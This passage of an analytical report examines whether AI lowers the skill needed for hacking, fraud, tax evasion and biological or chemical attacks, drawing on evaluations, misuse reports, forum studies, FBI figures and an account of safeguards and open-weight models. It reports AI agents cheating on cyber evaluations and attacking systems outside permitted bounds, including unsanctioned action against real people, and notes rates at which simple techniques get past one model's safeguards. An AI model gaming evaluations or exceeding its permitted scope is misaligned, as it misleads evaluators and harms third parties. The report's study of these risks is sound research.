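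Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate on this network, but they are weak evidence about other networks. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model succeeded as well as whether it did. However, AISI regards the Zero Energy result as a lower bound on the models' ability.

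The median run cost $168, a little over half of what the cheapest successful hacker in Mirian's study charged to get into one Gmail account. Real networks have defenders, but even if only one attempt in ten worked (an invented rate), a break-in would cost roughly $1,700 in computing, very little compared with a ransom from a company. The cost of personal attention, which Herley argues makes most targets unprofitable, would therefore do little to protect such a company.

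An ordinary user can't simply switch off the safeguards, but open-weight models may soon make that unnecessary. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Chen reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have abilities similar to the Astra models' by 2027. That forecast assumes the past gap will continue, but AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its comparison whether open-weight models would match the jumps that closed ones had made since February.

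### Harder targets

Other tests show where the best hackers may still have an advantage. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, including the search for flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
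| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either there were too few challenges for a reliable ranking, or what makes a challenge hard for people isn't quite what makes it hard for a model. The zeros in the last row fit the Ptaceks' description of a small group of researchers whose best work other people can't match. But these figures don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, and models may soon score above zero in that row.

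AISI also measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. If that rate held for a year, the horizon would grow almost sixfold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded that trend.

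### Answering, planning and doing

The best-known tests of AI alone in biology and chemistry consist of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outscored 94% of the experts. Both the test and the model are now old, so the result is mainly useful for showing that, by spring 2025, a public model could already answer this kind of question better than most specialists.

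The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of AISI tests of more than 30 leading AI systems, in fields including chemistry and biology. It also found that models were better than scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Answering such questions well is only the first of three kinds of work. Someone also has to combine many answers into a plan with no fatal gap, and then carry it out with real materials. Later tests suggest that each step is harder for AI than the one before. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, Claude Mythos Preview didn't produce a plan for a biological attack free of critical shortcomings, although by then models had been beating virologists at individual questions for a year. Even a correct plan would still require lab work. Hacking has no comparable gap between planning and doing, because running the commands a model writes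 carries out the attack.

Laboratory robots could narrow the gap in the physical sciences. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko and colleagues connected a system based on GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it carry out two common, harmless types of reaction. The system planned the experiments and ran them. People still carried the sample plates between machines, but they made none of the decisions, and their work required no training in chemistry, only the ability to follow directions.

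These were well-understood reactions in a laboratory that experts had set up, so the result can't be extended to a difficult biological process. Ouagrham-Gormley's objection also applies, because somebody has to notice when a machine is faulty and work out why. With a remote laboratory, that person works for the laboratory, and the customer may never need to handle the equipment.

That would remove much of the barrier that stopped Hong's novices, but the laboratory's staff would be a new one. They handle the materials and can see what the customer has ordered, so they can refuse the job or report it. How much this protects us depends on whether they check orders and would recognise a dangerous one that a customer had split among several companies. Someone who bought his own automated laboratory would avoid these staff, but would need the skill to install, supply and repair it. For now, the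 OPCW's inspectors describe such laboratories as mostly confined to advanced research, so they have not yet removed the barrier, though they could later.

A fair test would give an AI agent using an automated laboratory the same harmless tasks that Hong's novices had. The agent's success rate would be better evidence about this risk than its answers to another set of questions.

### Can a non-expert check the work?

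Even an AI that does all the work needs someone to tell it what to do and judge the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do this with an AI agent. Eight counted as experts in data science and 12 as novices. Each had 30 minutes to use the same agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave the company.

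The task's data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a proxy for it. Working alone, the agent built the proxy from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but that figure was meaningless because the reasoning was circular.

Novices delegated more to the agent and got further. Half of them produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Experts spent more of their time examining the data and questioning the agent. When the researchers later asked participants what they understood about their own work, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, though in groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Of the 15 people who reached a working model, 11 had the circular one, and none of them noticed.

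Those 11 included four experts. The two people who recognised or avoided the trap were both data scientists, so expertise seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for catching the error. Three experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the whole job to several agents and run out of time to read the result. Asking the AI to check itself didn't help the two novices who tried it. Both finished everything the task required but missed the error.

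Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The participants also had only half an hour for a task that job applicants had been given days to do, and they used a model that is no longer among the best. Still, the study suggests that an unskilled user is helpless when a bad result looks just like a good one.

Crimes differ in how easily a non-expert can tell whether an AI system's work has succeeded. A hacker can see whether the agent got into the network, and a fraudster can see whether the money arrived. Neither has to understand how it happened or explain the method to a manager. A tax scheme that won't survive an audit, however, looks fine for years. A faulty laboratory protocol looks fine until someone tries it, and even then a beginner may not be able to tell whether the protocol or his own technique caused the failure.

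Success in hacking is easy to recognise, but a user without expertise may not notice that his agent is attracting attention. Yu's experienced testers often let their agents attack systems outside the permitted area. AISI reports that agents in one of its routine tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". If specialists can't always keep an agent within bounds, a novice criminal probably can't either, and he could be caught because of something he never asked the agent to do. This risk might deter a cautious person, but it doesn't protect victims from less cautious ones.

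### Extracting what experts can't explain

The argument that tacit knowledge protects us assumes that AI can learn only what somebody has written down. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this limit in a harmless field, teaching arithmetic to young children.

The researchers used a collection of 700 written conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake and a tutor replies. Each mistake has one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They gave conversations of this kind to GPT-4o and asked it to work out the steps experts take in deciding what to say. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave them different kinds of guidance and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained in five groups.

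People given the steps the model drew from the conversations came closer to the experts' standard than people given the experts' own account of their method, which earlier researchers had obtained through interviews. The experts evidently did things they hadn't managed to describe, and the model found some of them. Most of what it captured concerned how experts phrase a reply. An AI model scored the replies for usefulness, care and sounding human, and Cho and colleagues asked experienced tutors to rate a sample as a check. The study didn't measure whether any child learned more.

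Tutoring by text is about the most favourable case possible, because everything the expert does is in the transcript and the novice's task is also to write a few sentences. At a laboratory bench, the important part may be a movement of the hand or the look of a dish of cells, and most of this goes unrecorded. Video and sensors might capture more, but anyone who read the resulting advice would still have to practise. Even the British physicists who watched a Soviet colleague demonstrate his sapphire measurements needed about a year to match them.

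The finding applies much better to crimes committed through words. A scam compound has records of thousands of conversations, including which ones ended in a payment, and a model could search them for whatever the most successful workers do. The finding may also apply to exploit development. The researcher the Ptaceks consulted doubted that AI could reproduce techniques nobody had written down, but hackers leave behind code and command histories, which record what they did even when nobody has explained it.

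### Where a skilled person is still needed

All four fields still need a skilled person, but at different stages of the work than before.

| Field | What AI has done alone in tests | Where skill still seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whole attacks on a hardened network without defenders | The hardest targets, and perhaps avoiding detection |
| Fraud | Finding personal details, writing messages, building trust | Taking large sums and moving the money |
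| Tax evasion | Proposing schemes, some with expert approval | Recognising schemes that will fail, and signing opinions |
| Chemistry and biology | Answering expert questions, drafting parts of plans | Judging the whole plan, bench work, finding out why it failed |

The hacking row rests on the newest evidence and has changed most. A person with no skill could have typed the goal that the Astra models received. For networks like Zero Energy, the remaining barriers for such a person are getting access to a model without safeguards and getting past whatever defenders the test left out. The fraud and tax rows rely on older models. Signing an opinion also requires professional standing, which no improvement in AI would supply.

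Chemistry and biology still require a skilled person at the bench, and the measurements for that stage are the oldest. AI has overtaken many specialists at answering questions and is getting better at planning, so more of the remaining protection depends on the difficulty of physical work. Aum's chemists had the necessary laboratory skill, but its biologists didn't. A group that has competent laboratory workers but no specialist to direct them is therefore likely to gain more from current models than a lone beginner.

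## Observed misuse and crime figures

If AI has weakened the expertise barrier as much as the tests suggest, people who couldn't have written malware or broken into a company a few years ago should now be doing it. AI companies, the police and researchers who read criminals' forums all publish evidence about fraud and hacking. Each source covers only part of the crime, and hardly anyone collects the data to measure offenders' skill.

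### What Anthropic found among its own users

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes criminals who had used its Claude models. According to the report, people with few technical skills had used AI to do things that once took years of training, such as developing ransomware. But the offenders in its main cases varied widely in skill.

| Offender | Skill without AI | What Claude supplied | Harm reported | How Anthropic found out |
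|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Apparently high | Carried out break-ins, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom demands | Possibly 17 or more organisations in a month | Its own investigators' search |
| Ransomware seller in Britain | Apparently low | Most of the difficult programming | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200, no count of victims | Not stated |
| North Korean remote workers | Apparently low | Job applications, interview answers, daily programming | Wages that fund weapons programmes | Public reports and tips from partners |
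| Russian-speaking malware developer | Strong | Programming | Malware that was probably in use within hours | Automated analysis of how people use Claude |
| Chinese group attacking Vietnam | High | Code, analysis and advice over nine months | Apparent break-ins at telecoms firms and government databases | Its own investigators' search |

The extortion case attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence about novices. The offender gave Claude a file of preferred methods, and Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might have taken "a team of sophisticated actors", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By his account, AI replaced the colleagues the offender might otherwise have needed. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but these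 figures don't measure losses, because Anthropic reports no payments.

The ransomware seller is closer to the kind of novice people fear AI will help. Anthropic says he seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude. But he knew what criminals wanted to buy and where to advertise it, which is also expertise. How much harm he did depends on whether anyone bought and used his kits, and Anthropic gives no figures for sales or use.

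The North Korean workers are the best evidence that AI removed a real shortage. They take remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities and send their wages home. The regime used to train such people for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could place. Anthropic found workers who apparently couldn't write basic code but held engineering jobs, and about 80% of their use of Claude looked like the daily work of someone already employed.

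Anthropic judged the North Korean workers' skill from the questions they asked AI, such as how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant. These questions show that the workers struggled with Western office life, but not that they couldn't program, since competent programmers also ask AI basic questions. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The scheme is older than these AI tools, so to tell what AI added, we would need to know how many workers it had before and after the tools became available.

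A skilled group may depend little on one company's AI. In another case, in October 2024, Anthropic banned accounts belonging to North Korean hackers before they had sent any prompts. The hackers still developed new malware and went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

### Who gets caught

Anthropic can observe only its own users. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Even when Anthropic can read a conversation, it often can't tell whether the malware worked or a victim paid.

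Detection also distorts the apparent mix of offenders. Suppose 100 skilled criminals and 20 novices misuse a model, and the company catches 5% of the skilled ones and half of the novices (all invented numbers). It will find 5 skilled criminals and 10 novices, so novices will make up two thirds of its cases although they are only a sixth of the offenders. Skilled criminals could instead be overrepresented if investigators concentrate on the most damaging operations, which skilled people are more likely to run.

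*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* warns that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. It also treats with caution a later Anthropic report on hackers who used AI for espionage, because the AI mostly ran widely available tools on a larger scale and a published rebuttal suggested that the AI often failed. AI companies have mixed incentives to publicize a frightening case, since it advertises their model's capability and their staff's vigilance but also reveals that their safeguards failed.

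### What criminals tell one another

Criminals' forums provide evidence of AI misuse that doesn't depend on any AI company. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. The researchers used keywords to select 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, and studied about 3,200 of them closely. They later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

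The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but very few novices who had had any success with it. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or produce working tools. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers also found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. AI had made more difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

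AI coding tools became common on the forums in early 2026, at about the same time as in ordinary software companies. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools. Other members announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Programming was no longer their main obstacle, but they still lacked customers or a workable business, much as Herley's password thieves lacked accomplices to move the money.

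The researchers argue that if AI were giving criminals large gains, someone would be selling the tools or sharing guides on the forums. But they also observed that when members asked for certain kinds of automated bot, others told them to use an AI company's ordinary product. This weakens the argument, because there is no market for a criminal tool if a normal subscription is enough, and a newcomer with a capable AI agent may never need to visit a forum. The study also leaves out private groups, as the researchers acknowledge, and its data end months before AISI reported that models had broken into AISI's hardest test network.

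In a smaller study, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) examined more than 160 forum conversations over seven months and found growing curiosity about AI. They expect AI to help novices and also to increase the scale and sophistication of experienced criminals' attacks.

The security company Sophos found much scepticism about AI on the forums in November 2023, and a year later its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a slight shift. By June 2026, when Sophos published its next analysis, *AI in the underground*, some members were worried that AI would take work away from people who write malware and scripts by hand. One also complained that the products would get worse as developers left the coding to AI, according to Palmer's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (2026).

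If those fears are justified, customers who used to hire a programmer can now manage without one, and the expertise barrier has weakened. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* gives the fears some support. Many forum members have reported falling prices and less freelance software work since January 2026, though some of that work was probably legal. But Sophos also saw more advertisements from criminals looking for AI specialists to hire or work with, so getting good results from AI seems to require its own skill, which many criminals don't yet have.

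Boasting makes all this evidence less reliable. Sophos had not validated many of the claims it collected, and it found sellers describing established hacking tools as "AI-enabled" after adding little more than convenience. One forum's administrator announced a tool he said he had refined with AI, but his wording was almost identical to someone else's post on X the day before. Sophos also notes that some criminals may be experimenting quietly. Those who find a profitable method have good reason to keep it from competitors.

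### What the FBI's figures can show

Forum posts are better evidence of attitudes than of harm. The most widely quoted American figures on harm come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the number of complaints, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives the losses and their 26% rise. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

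| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Reported losses | about $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Average loss per complaint | about $19,300 | about $20,700 | +7% |

Most of the increase came from more complaints, and a smaller part came from larger losses. More complaints could mean more criminals, the same criminals reaching more people, or more victims deciding to report.

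The 2025 report was the first to include a count of complaints involving AI: 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Total losses rose by roughly $4.3 billion, so even if AI had caused all $893 million, and there had been no such losses the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise.

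However, the FBI was counting complaints that "contained references to" AI, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts it. A victim may talk to a chatbot for weeks without realising it, and that loss won't be included. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher, but $893 million isn't strictly a floor, because someone who put money into a fake AI company might mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudster never used it.

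A change in reporting could produce the whole rise in reported losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* contrasts the $20.9 billion in reported losses with an estimated true total of $150 billion. If the true total had been $150 billion in both years, victims would have reported 11% of it in 2024 and 14% in 2025, and that increase alone would look like a 26% rise in crime. The true total is very uncertain. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites estimates above $500 billion a year, though these may not cover the same kinds of crime.

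Cryptocurrency is another possible explanation, because an easier way to collect money can increase losses without making more people capable of fraud. Losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). That rise is about half of the total increase. AI may still have contributed, since a scammer can use AI to persuade the victim and cryptocurrency to collect the money.

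### The Binance theft

A single crime can be just as hard to attribute to AI. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, before Binance had published its findings, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one commentator's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also said that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

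The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies responsibility. The FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. If the FBI is right, experienced state hackers carried out the Binance theft, so it is not evidence that AI has enabled novices to commit such crimes.

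Binance's incident report, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes five months of work by the attackers. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September they posed as an employer and interviewed another engineer over several rounds, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two more developers.

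Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI. The attackers used familiar methods for the other steps, and "none of it required a model", he told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). His reading fits the published facts better than Zhao's, but the attackers may still have used AI for steps that didn't require it. They could have used a model to research the engineers or write messages to them, and Binance might have no way of knowing. Both men have an interest in their own account. Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, and a theft looks harder to prevent if AI made it possible.

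The speed of the laundering is also weak evidence that AI was involved. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent.

The victim's AI tool may matter more in future, but for a different reason from the loss of the expertise barrier. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* noted that many of AI's first effects on crime were expected to come from its adoption by legitimate companies, because this changes the targets. An intruder who gains control of a company's internal AI system can use its access to large amounts of data. This harm could grow even if the number of people able to break in stayed the same.

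Thefts this large also distort the statistics. The $6.3 billion equals 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Greig reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, so those totals mostly measure how well one government's hackers are doing. A thousand novices stealing $10,000 each would add $10 million, too little to notice in the annual figure.

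### Separating new offenders from faster ones

A rise in total losses could come from an influx of novices or from higher output by existing criminals, and the totals alone can't show which. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters have 20 victims each, and the number of victims then rises from 20,000 to 25,000. The increase could come from 250 newcomers who also have 20 victims each, or from the original 1,000 reaching 25 each. The complaint figures would be identical, but only the first case would show that AI had weakened the expertise barrier by letting new people in.

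Other data would differ:

| Evidence | If novices are entering | If existing criminals are faster |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate offenders | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Victims per offender | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Offenders with no record or training | A larger share | Little change |
| Failed attempts for each success | Probably rises | Could go either way |

The number of failed attacks is the weakest evidence of how skilled the attackers are. With AI, each attempt takes so little effort that even a skilled criminal may accept many failures, as NorForge's study of agent-run attacks suggests. A rise in clumsy attacks could therefore come from skilled or unskilled criminals.

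Counting offenders is harder than counting victims. Investigators can link crimes that share a payment address or a piece of code, and treat each cluster as one person or gang. Anthropic expects AI to make attribution harder because code written with AI has the model's style, which could make unrelated offenders look like one gang.

Seized computers could be more informative. An offender's chat history might show what he asked AI to do, and his earlier files or work might show whether he could already do it himself. If police recorded this in the same way for every cybercrime arrest, they could see whether the share of untrained offenders was rising. The data would still leave out offenders who weren't caught, but a steady bias matters less for a trend than for a single year's figure.

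AI companies could publish regular counts of misuse as well as striking cases. Each quarter, a company could report how many accounts it banned for cybercrime and how many of their users showed signs of earlier skill, judged by a fixed standard. It would also need to say when its detection methods changed, because otherwise better detection would look like more crime.

Benoît Dupont has suggested tracking what share of criminal products on sale are advertised as using AI. He told Help Net Security, in *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, that sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI, because it gives them a competitive advantage. For the same reason, some will falsely claim to use it. This data would be cheap to collect and could give an early warning that AI was spreading, but it wouldn't show who was buying. Recording how long each buyer and seller had been active would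 help a little, although an experienced criminal can open a new account.

Even good evidence of new offenders wouldn't prove that AI had led them to crime. They might have started because they lost their jobs or found an easier way to collect payments. Researchers would need to compare places where AI removed an obstacle with places where the obstacle was already low. For fraud, they could use language differences, since few foreign scammers could write convincing Finnish before AI, but many could write English. If fraud from abroad grew much faster in Finland than in Britain once AI could write fluent Finnish, AI would be a likely cause. Hacking has no equally obvious comparison, because a software flaw is the same in every country.

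## Substitute barriers inside AI systems

Someone who gets his skill from an AI system doesn't need help from a chemist, an accountant or a hired hacker, so none of them can turn him away. AI companies try to make up for this with *safeguards*, measures in or around an AI system meant to stop it from helping with harm. Safeguards are one kind of *substitute barrier*, a deliberate measure meant to replace the protection that scarce expertise used to provide. Each safeguard replaces a different part of that protection.

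| Safeguard | How it works | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The expert's refusal |
| Classifier | A separate program blocks dangerous answers | A second gatekeeper, such as the bank in a tax scheme |
| Account monitoring | The company looks for signs of misuse and bans or reports users | The expert's report to the authorities |
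| Verified access | Only vetted professionals can use the model | The small number of skilled people |
| Removal of training data | The model learns less of the dangerous skill | Long training, and failure without it |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) noted that safety frameworks listed several of these measures without specifying which ones suited biological risks.

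### How often a refusal stops anyone

Aguirre and colleagues report that in RAND's hacking trial, a model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants (roughly 16 of the about 78 people in the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed participants down, which in Herley's model makes an attack slightly more expensive. A human expert's refusal is usually a bigger obstacle, because the client has to find another expert.

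Even a small delay might discourage some beginners, though it is unlikely to stop a patient terrorist. AI helped RAND's novices most with getting started, and a person whose first question is refused may not ask another.

Refusals seem to have mattered even less in Zhang's biology study, where 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting relevant information. Zhang and colleagues based this figure mainly on free-text comments, so it counts people who didn't mention a problem, which is weaker evidence than if they had all said there was none. Many of the questions came from ordinary scientific tests that a company might reasonably let a model answer. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one Claude model in the study that Anthropic released under its stricter biological safeguards.

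Those safeguards include a classifier that checks the model's output and blocks anything related to biological weapons. Because it is separate from the model, it can stop a dangerous answer when refusal training fails. Amodei concedes that users can get past any model's training, but says Anthropic's classifiers have generally been highly robust, even against sophisticated attacks.

Anthropic has also compared its safeguards with a competitor's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. Because Anthropic ran the comparison itself, an independent test would be more convincing.

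The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the previous version of the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Those tasks are hard to judge because a security researcher with permission might ask for the same thing.

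Classifiers also cost money. Amodei puts them at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, so a company spending $1 billion a year to run such models could save almost $50 million by dropping classifiers. He worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them, since nothing requires companies to keep them. KPMG's tax professional made much the same argument against registering tax shelters.

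### Reporting and vetting

Monitoring can make refusals much more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training and classifiers together stop 99.5% of harmful attempts. A user who makes 100 attempts still has about a 39% chance of getting help. If monitoring leads to a ban for one in ten blocked attempts, and a ban ends the user's efforts, that chance falls to about 5%, even if the user would otherwise have kept trying indefinitely.

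A ban may not end a user's efforts. The North Korean hackers whom Anthropic banned in 2024 carried on without its help. Monitoring can also come too late, as it did with the extortionist who used Claude. And it requires companies to examine their customers' conversations, most of which have nothing to do with crime.

Verified access is stricter, because it keeps most people from using the model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a substantial benefit, but the count doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

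Vetting can confirm that someone has a legitimate job, but it can't reliably establish their intentions. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher blamed for the anthrax letters, would presumably have qualified for a verified-access programme in biology. Verified access therefore restores the expertise barrier, which doesn't stop the rare expert who wants to do harm.

### Leaving material out of training

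A company can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in the autumn of 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking-related data from the training material and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Moonshot said it didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do in hacking.

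Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model would otherwise have improved on its predecessor by about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain. They also did little to reduce what criminals could obtain, because DeepSeek's model was available and scored higher.

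The effect may have been small because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored 65.7% on one coding test, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Removing data might work better in biology if dangerous knowledge there is easier to separate from useful knowledge. Moonshot's test doesn't show whether it is, or whether the reduction would last once other people could modify the model.

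### What experts expect safeguards to do

Nobody can measure how many biological attacks a safeguard has prevented, so researchers have asked experts for forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Respondents estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

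The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

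In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the countermeasures remove 0.85 of them, or almost nine tenths. This reduction can't all be attributed to AI safeguards, because the last row also assumes that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. It further assumes that the leading models are closed, meaning that only their developers hold the parameters. The forecast therefore doesn't describe 2026, when powerful open-weight models are available.

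The experts also underestimated AI's progress. Most didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This doesn't make their risk estimates wrong, since those rest on different knowledge, but they would have put the risk at 1.5% if they had known what AI could already do.

### Models that anyone can download

Most safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once anyone can download a model, monitoring, classifiers and bans can't apply to every copy, and people can often easily reverse refusal training. The developer can't withdraw the model either. Kraakman argued that gatekeeping is effective only if a wrongdoer can't get the same help elsewhere, so the safeguards on closed models protect most against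 misuse of abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

How long that protection lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open-weight model's score on a general index to the first public closed model that had reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated an average gap on its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models could complete. For hacking alone, AISI's estimate can be compared with Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

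| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading open models | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

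These estimates use different tests, so the differences between them don't show a trend. AISI's own measurements are more comparable with one another and show the gap narrowing since 2025. Raschka measures each gap from the day a closed model became public, but companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. CAISI measured how far models got in building exploits for known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 but still couldn't complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block this kind of exploit work.

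The difference was much smaller for scientific knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. These tests don't measure practical laboratory skill, and the one on sensitive biology didn't check whether the answers were correct. But for knowledge that can be written down, an open-weight model may already be able to supply nearly everything that safeguards on closed models protect.

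A criminal who switched to an open-weight model would not have to pay more, either. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was noticeably less capable.

### Is the delay long enough to prepare?

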